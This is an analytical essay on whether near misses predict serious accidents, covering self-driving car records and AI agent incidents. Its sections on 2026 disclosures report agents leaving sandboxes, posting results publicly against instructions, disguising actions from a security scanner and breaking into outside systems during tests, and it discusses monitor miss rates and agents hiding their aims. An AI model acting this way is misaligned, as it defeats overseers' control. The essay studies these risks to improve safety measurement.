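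Waymo had the most miles per disengagement among the leading companies in the 2018 filings and later did well, but one success is little evidence that disengagement rates predict crash rates. A proper test would compare several companies' disengagement rates with their later crash rates, and only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

The data allow a rough test of the accident triangle, because Teoh and colleagues also identified minor contacts that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. Waymo's cars, with and without safety drivers, had 399 of these contacts and 89 crashes that were more serious. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 91 minor contacts and 50 of the more serious crashes, whereas Waymo's ratio would imply about 20.

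That forecast would have been too low by more than half. The comparison is imperfect because Cruise drove mainly in San Francisco while Waymo's operations were more spread out, and the companies may have described minor contacts differently. But the result shows why a ratio from one fleet can't safely be applied to another. Crash severity also varied with speed. Among all the companies, 14% of crashes were serious enough to count when the self-driving car was stationary, compared with 43% when it was travelling at 11 to 44 mph. If a fleet moves from quiet streets to faster roads, the same number of minor contacts may come with many more serious crashes.

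Even Waymo's crash trend is uncertain. Its rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but those figures come from 16 and 47 crashes. A fall at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten even if the cars had not improved. Near-miss data that showed a one-third improvement over the same period could therefore appear to have predicted the fall even if the underlying crash rate had not changed.

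Different kinds of crash can also change by different amounts, so a good forecast of rear-end crashes would be little help in predicting crashes with cyclists. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Their estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, although that estimate rests on three crashes and is compatible with a large improvement.

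These outcomes are still difficult to monitor continuously. The researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and read the descriptions one by one. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. It is hard to test whether close calls predict serious accidents if those accidents take years to count.

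### Uber's warnings before Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Teoh and colleagues, this crash and another involving Cruise were enough to shut down self-driving programmes.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Tempe crash, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second because Uber had designed it to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone and reacted too late.

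Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck operation, emailed colleagues a warning about the car programme. He wrote that the cars were having frequent accidents, with a car damaged nearly every other day in February, and that the company was not responding properly to incidents or to drivers' poor performance. The Information published the email's contents that December.

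Uber's intervention record also looked bad. The New York Times reported shortly after the crash that Uber had been struggling to average 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo was reporting about 5,600 in California. The companies probably counted interventions differently, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold gap.

Uber's intervention numbers showed that its software needed constant supervision, but they did not by themselves predict Herzberg's death. Apple's broad count came to one event every 0.32 miles, and none of its test cars killed anyone. A rule that predicted deaths from intervention rates alone would have rated Apple a greater risk than Uber. Uber's rate did not measure whether the driver would be watching at the critical moment, or whether anything would stop the car if the driver was not.

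Uber's earlier crashes did not clearly resemble the Tempe crash either. The Safety Board counted 37 crashes in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car. A forecast based on that record would have predicted more minor collisions.

The weakening of Uber's safeguards was the more useful warning. In late 2017 the company cut the number of people in each car from two to one, so nobody was left to notice if the driver stopped paying attention. Together with the disabled braking, this made a software error more likely to cause harm, even if errors became no more frequent. An inattentive driver also intervenes less often, so this danger could have made the intervention record look better. Miller's email was more relevant to the problem than the count was, because it described how the company handled close calls.

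### The order of events in 2026

Three sets of disclosures about AI agents came close together in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to a reader's comment on the newsletter thezvi, this disclosure came a day after the first. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests.

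The fact that one event was announced before another doesn't show that it could have served as a warning, because announcements can come well after the events they describe. OpenAI had already restored limited access several weeks before its July article, so the pause itself came earlier still. Anthropic found its cases by searching stored transcripts, so those break-ins happened before the company knew about them.

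OpenAI's paused model had got around the limits of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a weakness, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and built on them. In another case, the model tried to retrieve private solutions to a problem and disguised what it was doing to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour.

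These were real breaches of the model's limits, although OpenAI reports no serious damage from them. They resemble the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed afterwards, because in each case an agent continued with a task beyond the boundary that people had intended. If the break-in at Hugging Face happened after the pause, OpenAI had seen a closely related problem in time to act on it. The dates in these accounts do not show which came first.

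### Foresight or hindsight?

OpenAI writes that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met such barriers. On that account, a count of attempts to leave the sandbox would have stayed close to zero and given little warning before a more persistent model arrived. Zhao and colleagues described the same problem for cars, where a long and reassuring trend is weak evidence of how safe the newest version is.

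Other evidence suggests that there were warning signs before the escapes. OpenAI's March report included an agent that had tried to get around an access restriction. In its July article, OpenAI wrote that earlier models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" in the sandbox, which could mean that some had looked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, argues that a model that knowingly searches for a way out is a serious problem even if it fails. A failed search would be a near miss with the same cause as a later escape. OpenAI gives no count of such searches, so outsiders can't tell whether they became more common before the new model's escapes.

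Whether these events show "the same pattern" also depends on how broadly the pattern is defined. If it means an agent going past a limit to finish its task, the March case, the paused model and the later break-ins all fit. A narrower definition would separate them, because OpenAI's paused model looked for a weakness in its sandbox, whereas a misconfiguration had connected Anthropic's tests to the internet, and Anthropic's models wrongly dismissed signs that their targets were real. Counting attempts to leave a sandbox would not have warned Anthropic about an open connection that nobody knew existed.

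Anyone who chooses the definition of a close call after the break-ins can make the earlier episodes look like obvious warnings. A fair assessment would also need to include the episodes that fit the same definition and led to nothing. Without them, nobody can say whether an attempted workaround makes a serious breach twice as likely or hardly more likely at all. The evidence shows that some agents tended to work around restrictions before the summer's disclosures, but not that anyone could have used the number of flagged episodes to predict when or where a break-in would happen.

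To prevent further trouble, OpenAI built new tests from its close calls, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

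One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI may have rated it as minor because the damage might have been limited to that machine. But if OpenAI rated it as minor because no damage occurred, that would repeat the mistake of judging a roof fall by whether anyone stood underneath. Events in a record meant to predict accidents should be graded by the harm they could plausibly have caused.

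OpenAI also reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is the kind of link required of a leading indicator. But it gives no predicted rate of misbehaviour and no observed rate to compare with it. OpenAI says it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, but that period was only several weeks. Mowshowitz objects that the fixes deal with individual symptoms and leave the model's tendency to break rules in place. If so, familiar close calls could become rarer while the chance of an unfamiliar one stays the same.

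### A forecast made in advance

A convincing study would fix its definition of a close call at the start. For cars, it could use California's new threshold for hard braking. For AI agents, it could count sessions in which the agent tried to reach a system outside its assigned task, whether or not a safeguard stopped it. The researchers would also fix the measure of exposure and keep a copy of the original monitor running, so that improvements to the monitor could not change the count.

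They would then publish a forecast before the outcomes were known. It would have to give the expected number of police-reportable crashes in the next 100 million miles, or of confirmed serious breaches in the next ten million agent sessions, with an uncertainty range, because "risk is rising" would be too vague. People who had not seen the forecast would classify the outcomes.

A forecast based on near misses should be more accurate than one that uses only exposure and the previous accident rate. In the mining study, exposure explained much of what first looked like a warning. If adding near misses doesn't improve the simpler forecast, they are not working as a leading indicator, though they may still help engineers find faults.

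This test is already practical for ordinary crashes. At Waymo's 2024 rate, 100 million driverless miles would result in about 118 police-reportable crashes. If near-miss data correctly predicted a one-third improvement, there would be about 79 crashes. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Waymo's total grew from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to more than 270 million by June 2026, so it now drives 100 million miles in well under a year. Waymo could run the study with its own data, but an outside group should hold the forecast and check the count.

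The researchers could issue a new forecast for each major software version and score every forecast, including the first one after a large change. A method that works only between updates would not help in the situation where OpenAI's tests failed.

The hardest problem is that people act on warnings. If near misses rise and a company fixes the cause, the predicted accidents may never happen, and a useful forecast will look wrong. Leaving a known danger in place for the sake of the study would be indefensible, so the researchers should forecast what they expect if nothing changes, and the company should log every fix with its date. Where a fix has to reach a fleet in stages anyway, the researchers could randomize the order of cities and compare those that have it with those still waiting. If the near misses and crashes share causes, both should fall first in the cities that receive the fix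 first.

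## How much the records can say about rare catastrophes

Waymo's cars drive enough miles in a year to test a forecast of ordinary crashes. Deaths are far rarer, and the worst outcomes people fear from AI agents have not happened. Estimates of these risks have to rely on records that may contain many near misses but few or no catastrophes.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose serious accidents happen independently of one another at an average rate of *a* per unit of exposure. The chance of seeing none in *T* units is $e^{-aT}$, which drops to 5% when *aT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3:

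$$e^{-aT} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

The rule of three puts a 95% upper bound of 3/*T* on the accident rate after *T* units of exposure without an accident. Any higher rate would have produced at least one accident more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but an accident-free record can't show how far below it is.

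*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

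These figures assume a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo has driven 271 million miles without a human driver. If those miles included no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. One death would raise it to about 1.75. The human average includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Leaving them out would lower the average and raise the number of miles needed to show that Waymo meets it.

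For AI agents, the unit of exposure might be a session. To show that fewer than one session in 10 million ends in catastrophe, a company would need 30 million sessions without one. Large developers can reach that number, since OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. But a rate of one in 10 million is not reassuring, because a company that ran 50 million sessions a year would expect five catastrophes in that time.

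Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is below 1%. By the rule of three, it needs 300 times as many past catastrophe-free sessions as it will run that year, whatever that number is. At 50 million sessions a year, that means 15 billion sessions. Growth makes this harder to reach because, if usage doubles every year, all past sessions together only about equal the coming year's. Even a record with no catastrophes is then compatible with a rate of three in that year.

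A clean record also rules out past catastrophes only if someone would have noticed them. People rarely overlook a fatal crash, but an agent that secretly copied confidential data might leave no visible damage. If the company would notice only half of such events, the upper bound doubles to 6/*T*.

### Why near misses do not tighten the bound

A company with 30 million clean sessions may also have 300 near misses on record. These look like extra evidence, because on each occasion a catastrophe could have followed and did not. With *k* near misses and no accident, the rule of three limits the conditional accident probability *p* to about 3/*k*. The near-miss rate is *k*/*T*, and multiplying the two gives a bound on the accident rate:

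$$a = \frac{k}{T}\times p \;\le\; \frac{k}{T}\times\frac{3}{k} = \frac{3}{T}$$

The number of near misses cancels out, as the table shows for 30 million sessions without an accident.

| Near misses | Near-miss rate | Upper bound on conditional accident probability | Upper bound on accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
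| 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A larger number of near misses means that danger is more common, but also that each near miss is less likely to end badly, and the two effects cancel out. Better logging doesn't change the result either. If only half of the near misses are recorded, the true near-miss rate is twice the recorded rate, but the bound on *p*, the chance that a near miss ends badly, is half as high, so the capture rate cancels out too.

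The cancellation doesn't depend on the rule of three. If near misses happen at random and each has the same chance *p* of becoming an accident, the number that become accidents is statistically independent of the number that don't. So someone who knows nothing else about *p* learns nothing about the accident rate by counting harmless events.

This calculation assumes that every accident develops from a near miss of a kind that could have been recorded. The bound from the clean record also covers accidents that develop in other ways, because it is based on the absence of accidents of any kind.

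To get a tighter bound, an analyst needs evidence about *p* from another source. Suppose engineers could establish that a near miss of this kind ends in catastrophe at most one time in 10,000. With 300 near misses in 30 million sessions, the accident rate would then be at most about one in a billion sessions, a hundred times lower than the bound from the clean record. That improvement depends entirely on the one-in-10,000 figure, so the new bound is only as reliable as the evidence for that figure.

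### What was left to stop the accident

Nuclear engineers estimate *p* by examining the safeguards that remained after something went wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this systematically since 1979 and calls it accident precursor analysis. An analyst starts with a model of the sequences of failures that could damage the plant's reactor core. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The commission classes an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

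The same steps can be applied to an agent. Suppose a filter lets through a command that would wipe a company's data, and an access restriction then stops it. The filter counts as failed. The restriction worked this time, but if it fails one time in 20, the analyst uses that figure instead of treating its success as certain. If the company's backup fails one time in 50, independently of the restriction, the near miss had a conditional accident probability of one in 1,000. Adding up these probabilities for all *k* near misses and dividing by exposure gives an estimate of the accident rate:

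$$a \approx \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k}{T}$$

If 290 of the 300 near misses each had a probability of one in 100,000 and the other ten each had one in 1,000, the probabilities would add up to 0.0129, and the estimated rate would be about one catastrophe in 2.3 billion sessions. The ten worst near misses would account for more than three-quarters of the estimate, though they are 3% of the count.

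The method suits reactors because operators have tested valves and pumps for decades and know roughly how often they fail. Engineers know much less about AI safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute measured miss rates from 0.2% to 23% for the same monitor, and using the higher figure instead of the lower would raise the estimated accident rate more than a hundredfold.

Safeguards may also fail together. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, let a dangerous command through one time in 1,000. But suppose all three use the same AI model, and the second misses half the commands that the first misses, and the third misses half the commands that get past both. A dangerous command then gets through one time in 40. A backup can be lost in the same failure, as at DataTalks.Club, where the agent deleted the automatic backups along with the database.

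### Extending the pattern of close calls

Another way to avoid the cancellation is to measure how close each event came to disaster. For two vehicles, a common measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until they would touch if neither changed speed or direction. A fleet might record many approaches under 1.5 seconds, fewer under one second and very few under half a second. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in data, provides a formula for extending that pattern to zero, where the vehicles touch.

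Under fairly general conditions, events beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follow a particular curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. Once an event has passed the threshold, the chance that it goes more than a distance *y* further is

$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ describes how far events typically go past the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the more extreme ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. When ξ is positive, very extreme events are more common than that formula gives, and when ξ is negative, there is a limit to how extreme an event can be.

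Suppose a fleet has 1,000 approaches per million miles that come under 1.5 seconds, and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. A crash lies 1.5 seconds beyond the threshold, so *y*/σ is 1.5/0.3 = 5.

| Shape | Chance that a close approach ends in a crash | Expected crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 6.7 |
| +0.1 | 1.73% | 17.3 |

Moving the shape from −0.1 to +0.1 raises the crash estimate about 18-fold. At −0.2, the formula would make a crash impossible. With 100 close approaches, the standard error of the shape is about 0.1, so the data could easily be compatible with every row of the table. In a real fit, the estimated scale would usually shift to partly offset the change in shape. That would narrow the 18-fold gap to about fivefold, which is still a large uncertainty for a company deciding whether to remove its safety drivers.

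Extreme value theory can estimate crash risk better than a simple count of near misses because it also uses how close each one came to a collision. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study that used it to model the safety of self-driving cars. But the extrapolation works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. Data on cars that braked late for a truck can help estimate how often a car will brake too late and hit one, but not how often a car will fail to brake at all.

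### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Language models are easier to study in this way than cars, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show an unwanted behaviour. The higher this probability, the closer a refusal came to being a failure.

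The highest elicitation probability in a set of questions tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. Let *Q* be the level that only one question in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q* shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose −ln *Q* is 10 for one question in 100 and 8 for one in 1,000. The factor is 0.8, so −ln *Q* should be 6.4 for one in 10,000 and about 5.1 for one in 100,000. The elicitation probability of the worst question would rise from about one in 22,000 in a set of 100 to about one in 170 in a set of 100,000. A researcher could forecast this rise from a test with only 1,000 questions.

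The forecast comes from a straight line fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities after they are transformed. This method uses the Gumbel form of extreme value theory, which sets the shape parameter to zero. Fixing the shape removes what was the largest source of uncertainty in the time-to-collision example, but only because the value is assumed, not estimated. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons for the assumption and check the forecasts against larger sets of questions.

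They tested the method on AI-written requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. When they used samples of 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a company to release an unsafe model.

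A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecasts add information about how the risk grows. A count of 900 refusals alone would show only that the model complies with fewer than about one request in 300.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how often it would do so were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial, and a model may act differently when it can do more than pick an answer.

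The forecasts also depend on future users asking the same kinds of questions as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in use. Their largest tests covered about a thousand times as many questions as the sample used to make the forecast. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead of all the harmful answers a model could give.

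*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a fixed answer. The researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the original was a thousand times less likely to give an answer, that answer counted as one-thousandth. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders seldom have for the leading commercial models.

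A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave a harmful answer at least once to 74% of them. An ordinary paraphrase of one question also raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast based on one set of wordings could therefore be far too low for users who phrase the same requests differently.

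Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risks for wordings outside their test sample. This was a fairly easy test, because both sets of wordings paraphrased the same questions and the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method breaks one small probability into several larger ones. For example, if one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, and one in ten of the prompts at each level reaches the next, then one prompt in 10,000 reaches the fourth. The researchers search near the worst prompts at each level, so they don't have to wait for a one-in-10,000 event in a random sample. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured very long and repetitive answers instead of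 dangerous actions. They warn that their probabilities apply to the artificial prompts they generated and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

OpenAI has tested forecasts of model misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in past conversations. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

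This method counts misbehaviour directly, so rare events would remain a problem even with better engineering. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards, but they concede that even this could miss risks created by a model's new abilities.

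### Using what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a system before it drives its first mile. In Bayesian inference, an analyst expresses this knowledge by assigning a probability to every possible accident rate, then updates those probabilities with the data. When the data contain no accidents, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which few people could justify in every detail.

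Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extend to self-driving cars, requires a much more limited claim, such as an engineer's 90% confidence that a car meets its design target of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The analyst considers every set of starting probabilities that fits this claim and uses the one that gives the least reassuring answer.

For a record without deaths, the least reassuring case is simple. The engineer's confidence θ falls entirely on the target rate ε, and the remaining probability falls just above *m*, the maximum rate the company wants to rule out. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then

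$$T = \frac{\ln\left(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\right)}{m - \varepsilon}$$

The 19 comes from 95% confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1. If *m* is the human death rate and θ is 90%, Zhao and colleagues find that the company needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is 10%, it needs 476 million. At 50% the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's result, and at 95% it gives zero, because the engineer was already 95% confident before the test.

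A company could therefore drive hundreds of millions fewer miles by claiming more confidence at the start. Zhao and colleagues want that confidence to come from evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly with established methods. The method partly guards against excessive claims, because it never supports a rate lower than the design target, however many clean miles the car drives. It can also be much stricter than ordinary statistics once deaths occur. In one example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach.

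### What near misses do well

Near misses are much more useful for detecting a change in danger than for measuring its level. If the probability that a near miss becomes an accident is stable, it cancels out when an analyst compares two periods.

The number of events needed to detect a doubling follows from how much counts vary by chance. For independent events, the square root of a count has a standard deviation of about one-half, whatever the size of the count. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change with a standard 5% significance test, the expected difference must be about 2.8 times as large as that, or 1.98. With *k* events before the change and 2*k* in an equal amount of exposure afterwards,

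$$\sqrt{2k} - \sqrt{k} = 1.98 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 23$$

A company therefore needs roughly 23 events before the change and 46 after it. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 2.1 billion miles to record 23 deaths. The test is practical with more frequent events, such as disengagements. Hong and colleagues counted 224 disengagements by Waymo in 2.7 million test miles between December 2017 and November 2019, or about 23 every two and a half months. Pony AI, a smaller company, had 43 over the same two years, so it would have needed more than a year to collect 23.

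Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a 20% rise requires about 430 events before it and 520 after, so at that pace Waymo would have needed nearly four years of data both before and after the rise. A company with a long, stable history already knows its old rate precisely, so it can detect a doubling with only about half as much driving afterward.

Real rates also vary more than this calculation assumes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that. If the counts have twice the variance expected from independent events, the company needs twice as many events. A company that ran a separate test every month would also have about a one-in-four chance of seeing at least one false increase in a year when nothing had changed.

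### Updates, shared failures and missing precursors

These calculations assume all exposure comes from the same system, but companies keep changing their systems. If 30 million clean sessions are spread evenly over ten versions of an agent, the newest version has only 3 million. Those sessions alone give an upper bound of one catastrophe per million sessions, instead of one per 10 million.

A company can count some of an older version's miles if it has good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven the 69 million clean miles needed in the example with 90% prior confidence. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, it needs about 19 million more clean miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version did. The new version can need more miles than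 the old one because the 90% prior confidence applied to the old design, and the engineers have only the weaker belief that the new design is at least as safe.

Near misses could reveal a bad update long before the company had driven that far, if the new version's failures show up in the record.

Copies of the same software can also fail together. The rule of three assumes that the 30 million sessions are independent, but a catastrophe might depend on a condition that many agents meet on the same day, such as a malicious web page that they all read. The number of days then matters more than the number of sessions. If the sessions took place over 150 days, the company has only 150 independent trials, and the upper bound is one catastrophic day in 50. The San Francisco power cut that stopped Waymo's cars was such a condition. Millions of miles driven on days with working traffic lights would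 have been poor evidence of how the fleet would cope with it.

An average rate also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. One failure per 10 million sessions could mean isolated accidents that people can deal with one at a time, or thousands of agents failing at once after a long period with no recorded failures. The second pattern could be far more damaging than the first, even though the average rate is the same.

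Some catastrophes may have no precursors. An agent that concealed its aims until it gained access to something important might make no failed attempts before then. The near-miss record would then contain no information about the danger, leaving only the bound from the clean sessions. That bound would be much weaker than it looks, because a session tests the agent only if it had an opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If 3,000 of the 30 million sessions offered one, the clean record shows only that the agent takes such opportunities less than about one time in 1,000. If a company then gave the agent the same access in 100,000 sessions, a rate consistent with that record could produce as many as 100 catastrophes.

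## How companies can improve the numbers without reducing the risk

A fleet's published numbers can improve while its cars stay just as dangerous. A company can narrow the definition of a reportable event, drive more miles in easy conditions, keep some activity outside the reporting rule, grade events as less severe, or withhold facts from the authorities. Some of these methods are deceptive and others are lawful or even sensible, but a reader can't tell from the lower count which kind was used.

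### Definitions, easy miles and severity

Apple's numbers appeared to improve when it switched to counting only "important disengagements", but it told the regulator, so a careful reader could allow for the change. A company that narrowed its definition without saying so would get the same apparent improvement, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing. This is possible in California's reports but has not been documented.

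A company can improve its disengagement rate by adding easy miles, without changing what counts as a disengagement. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 city miles a month with ten disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles. It then adds 90,000 freeway miles with three more disengagements. The overall rate improves to one every 7,700 miles, although the cars need help in the city as often as before. Deliberate padding is only a possibility, and companies have good reasons to test on freeways. Zhao and colleagues show how an assessor can allow for a car's move to a "less stressful" environment, provided the assessor knows about the move.

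Severity labels leave companies even more room for choice. During Tesla's second-quarter earnings call in 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI software, told investors that its unsupervised robotaxis had recorded "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles. He said that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Federal crash reports have no "notable" category, so nobody can calculate the same figure for a rival.

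The distance, 380,000 miles, is also short. In the insurance institute's study of Waymo, the human rate was 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, people would have about 1.5 crashes over the same distance, and about one time in five they would have none. The comparison is rough because those people drove in Waymo's areas, not Tesla's.

### Tesla's driving outside the rule

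California's disengagement rule covered autonomous cars but not driver assistance, in which the system steers and brakes while a person supervises and stays responsible. Tesla classifies its Full Self-Driving software as driver assistance. In November 2020 it told the state's DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or road debris, among other things. A month later, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), it wrote that the feature would remain driver assistance even after its full release. The Deep Dive quotes Tesla as explaining that it did not expect improvements that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task.

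When Tesla owners in California took over from Full Self-Driving, the takeovers never entered the state's data. Tesla has documented only 562 autonomous test miles there since 2016, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock As Tesla Fails To Apply*. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) reports that 2025 was its sixth year in a row with none. For 2019, Tesla reported a single demonstration run, without disengagements. According to Electrek, Tesla explained that it did most of its testing away from California's public roads or in "shadow mode", in which the software runs in customers' cars without controlling them.

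What Tesla told the California DMV about its technology may look like evasion, but it fits a product that needs constant supervision. The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* describes the agency's later case that Tesla's advertising had made driver assistance sound like autonomous driving. The ruling against that advertising therefore supports the company's earlier description.

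The rule was mainly at fault because it divided cars by who was responsible for the driving. An owner's intervention to stop a supervised car from turning into traffic can reveal as much about its software as an intervention by a professional safety driver. Because the records included no Tesla disengagements, readers could not use them to learn how often owners had to step in.

Federal crash reporting covers both groups, but Tesla had the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) withhold its crash narratives from the public data as confidential business information. In a 2025 lawsuit in which The Washington Post sought withheld crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked, a comparison safety researchers would also want to make. The redactions stopped outsiders from checking whether several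 crashes had the same cause, although NHTSA could still read the narratives and the number of crashes did not change.

### What Cruise showed its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She was seriously injured. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

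Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. In a report that Cruise (2024) made public, the firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself".

| Authority | What Cruise presented on 3 October | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
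| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, with no mention of the dragging | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, but its written reports omitted the dragging until 3 November |
| California DMV | A video that may not have shown the dragging, with no mention of it | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call, with no mention of the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |
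| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, without technical trouble | Officials noticed during the meeting that the car had moved again, and asked about it |

Cruise's staff had expected questions at the NHTSA meeting. According to their preparation notes, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue". During the meeting, the presenter's home internet connection kept failing, and nobody described what the officials could not see.

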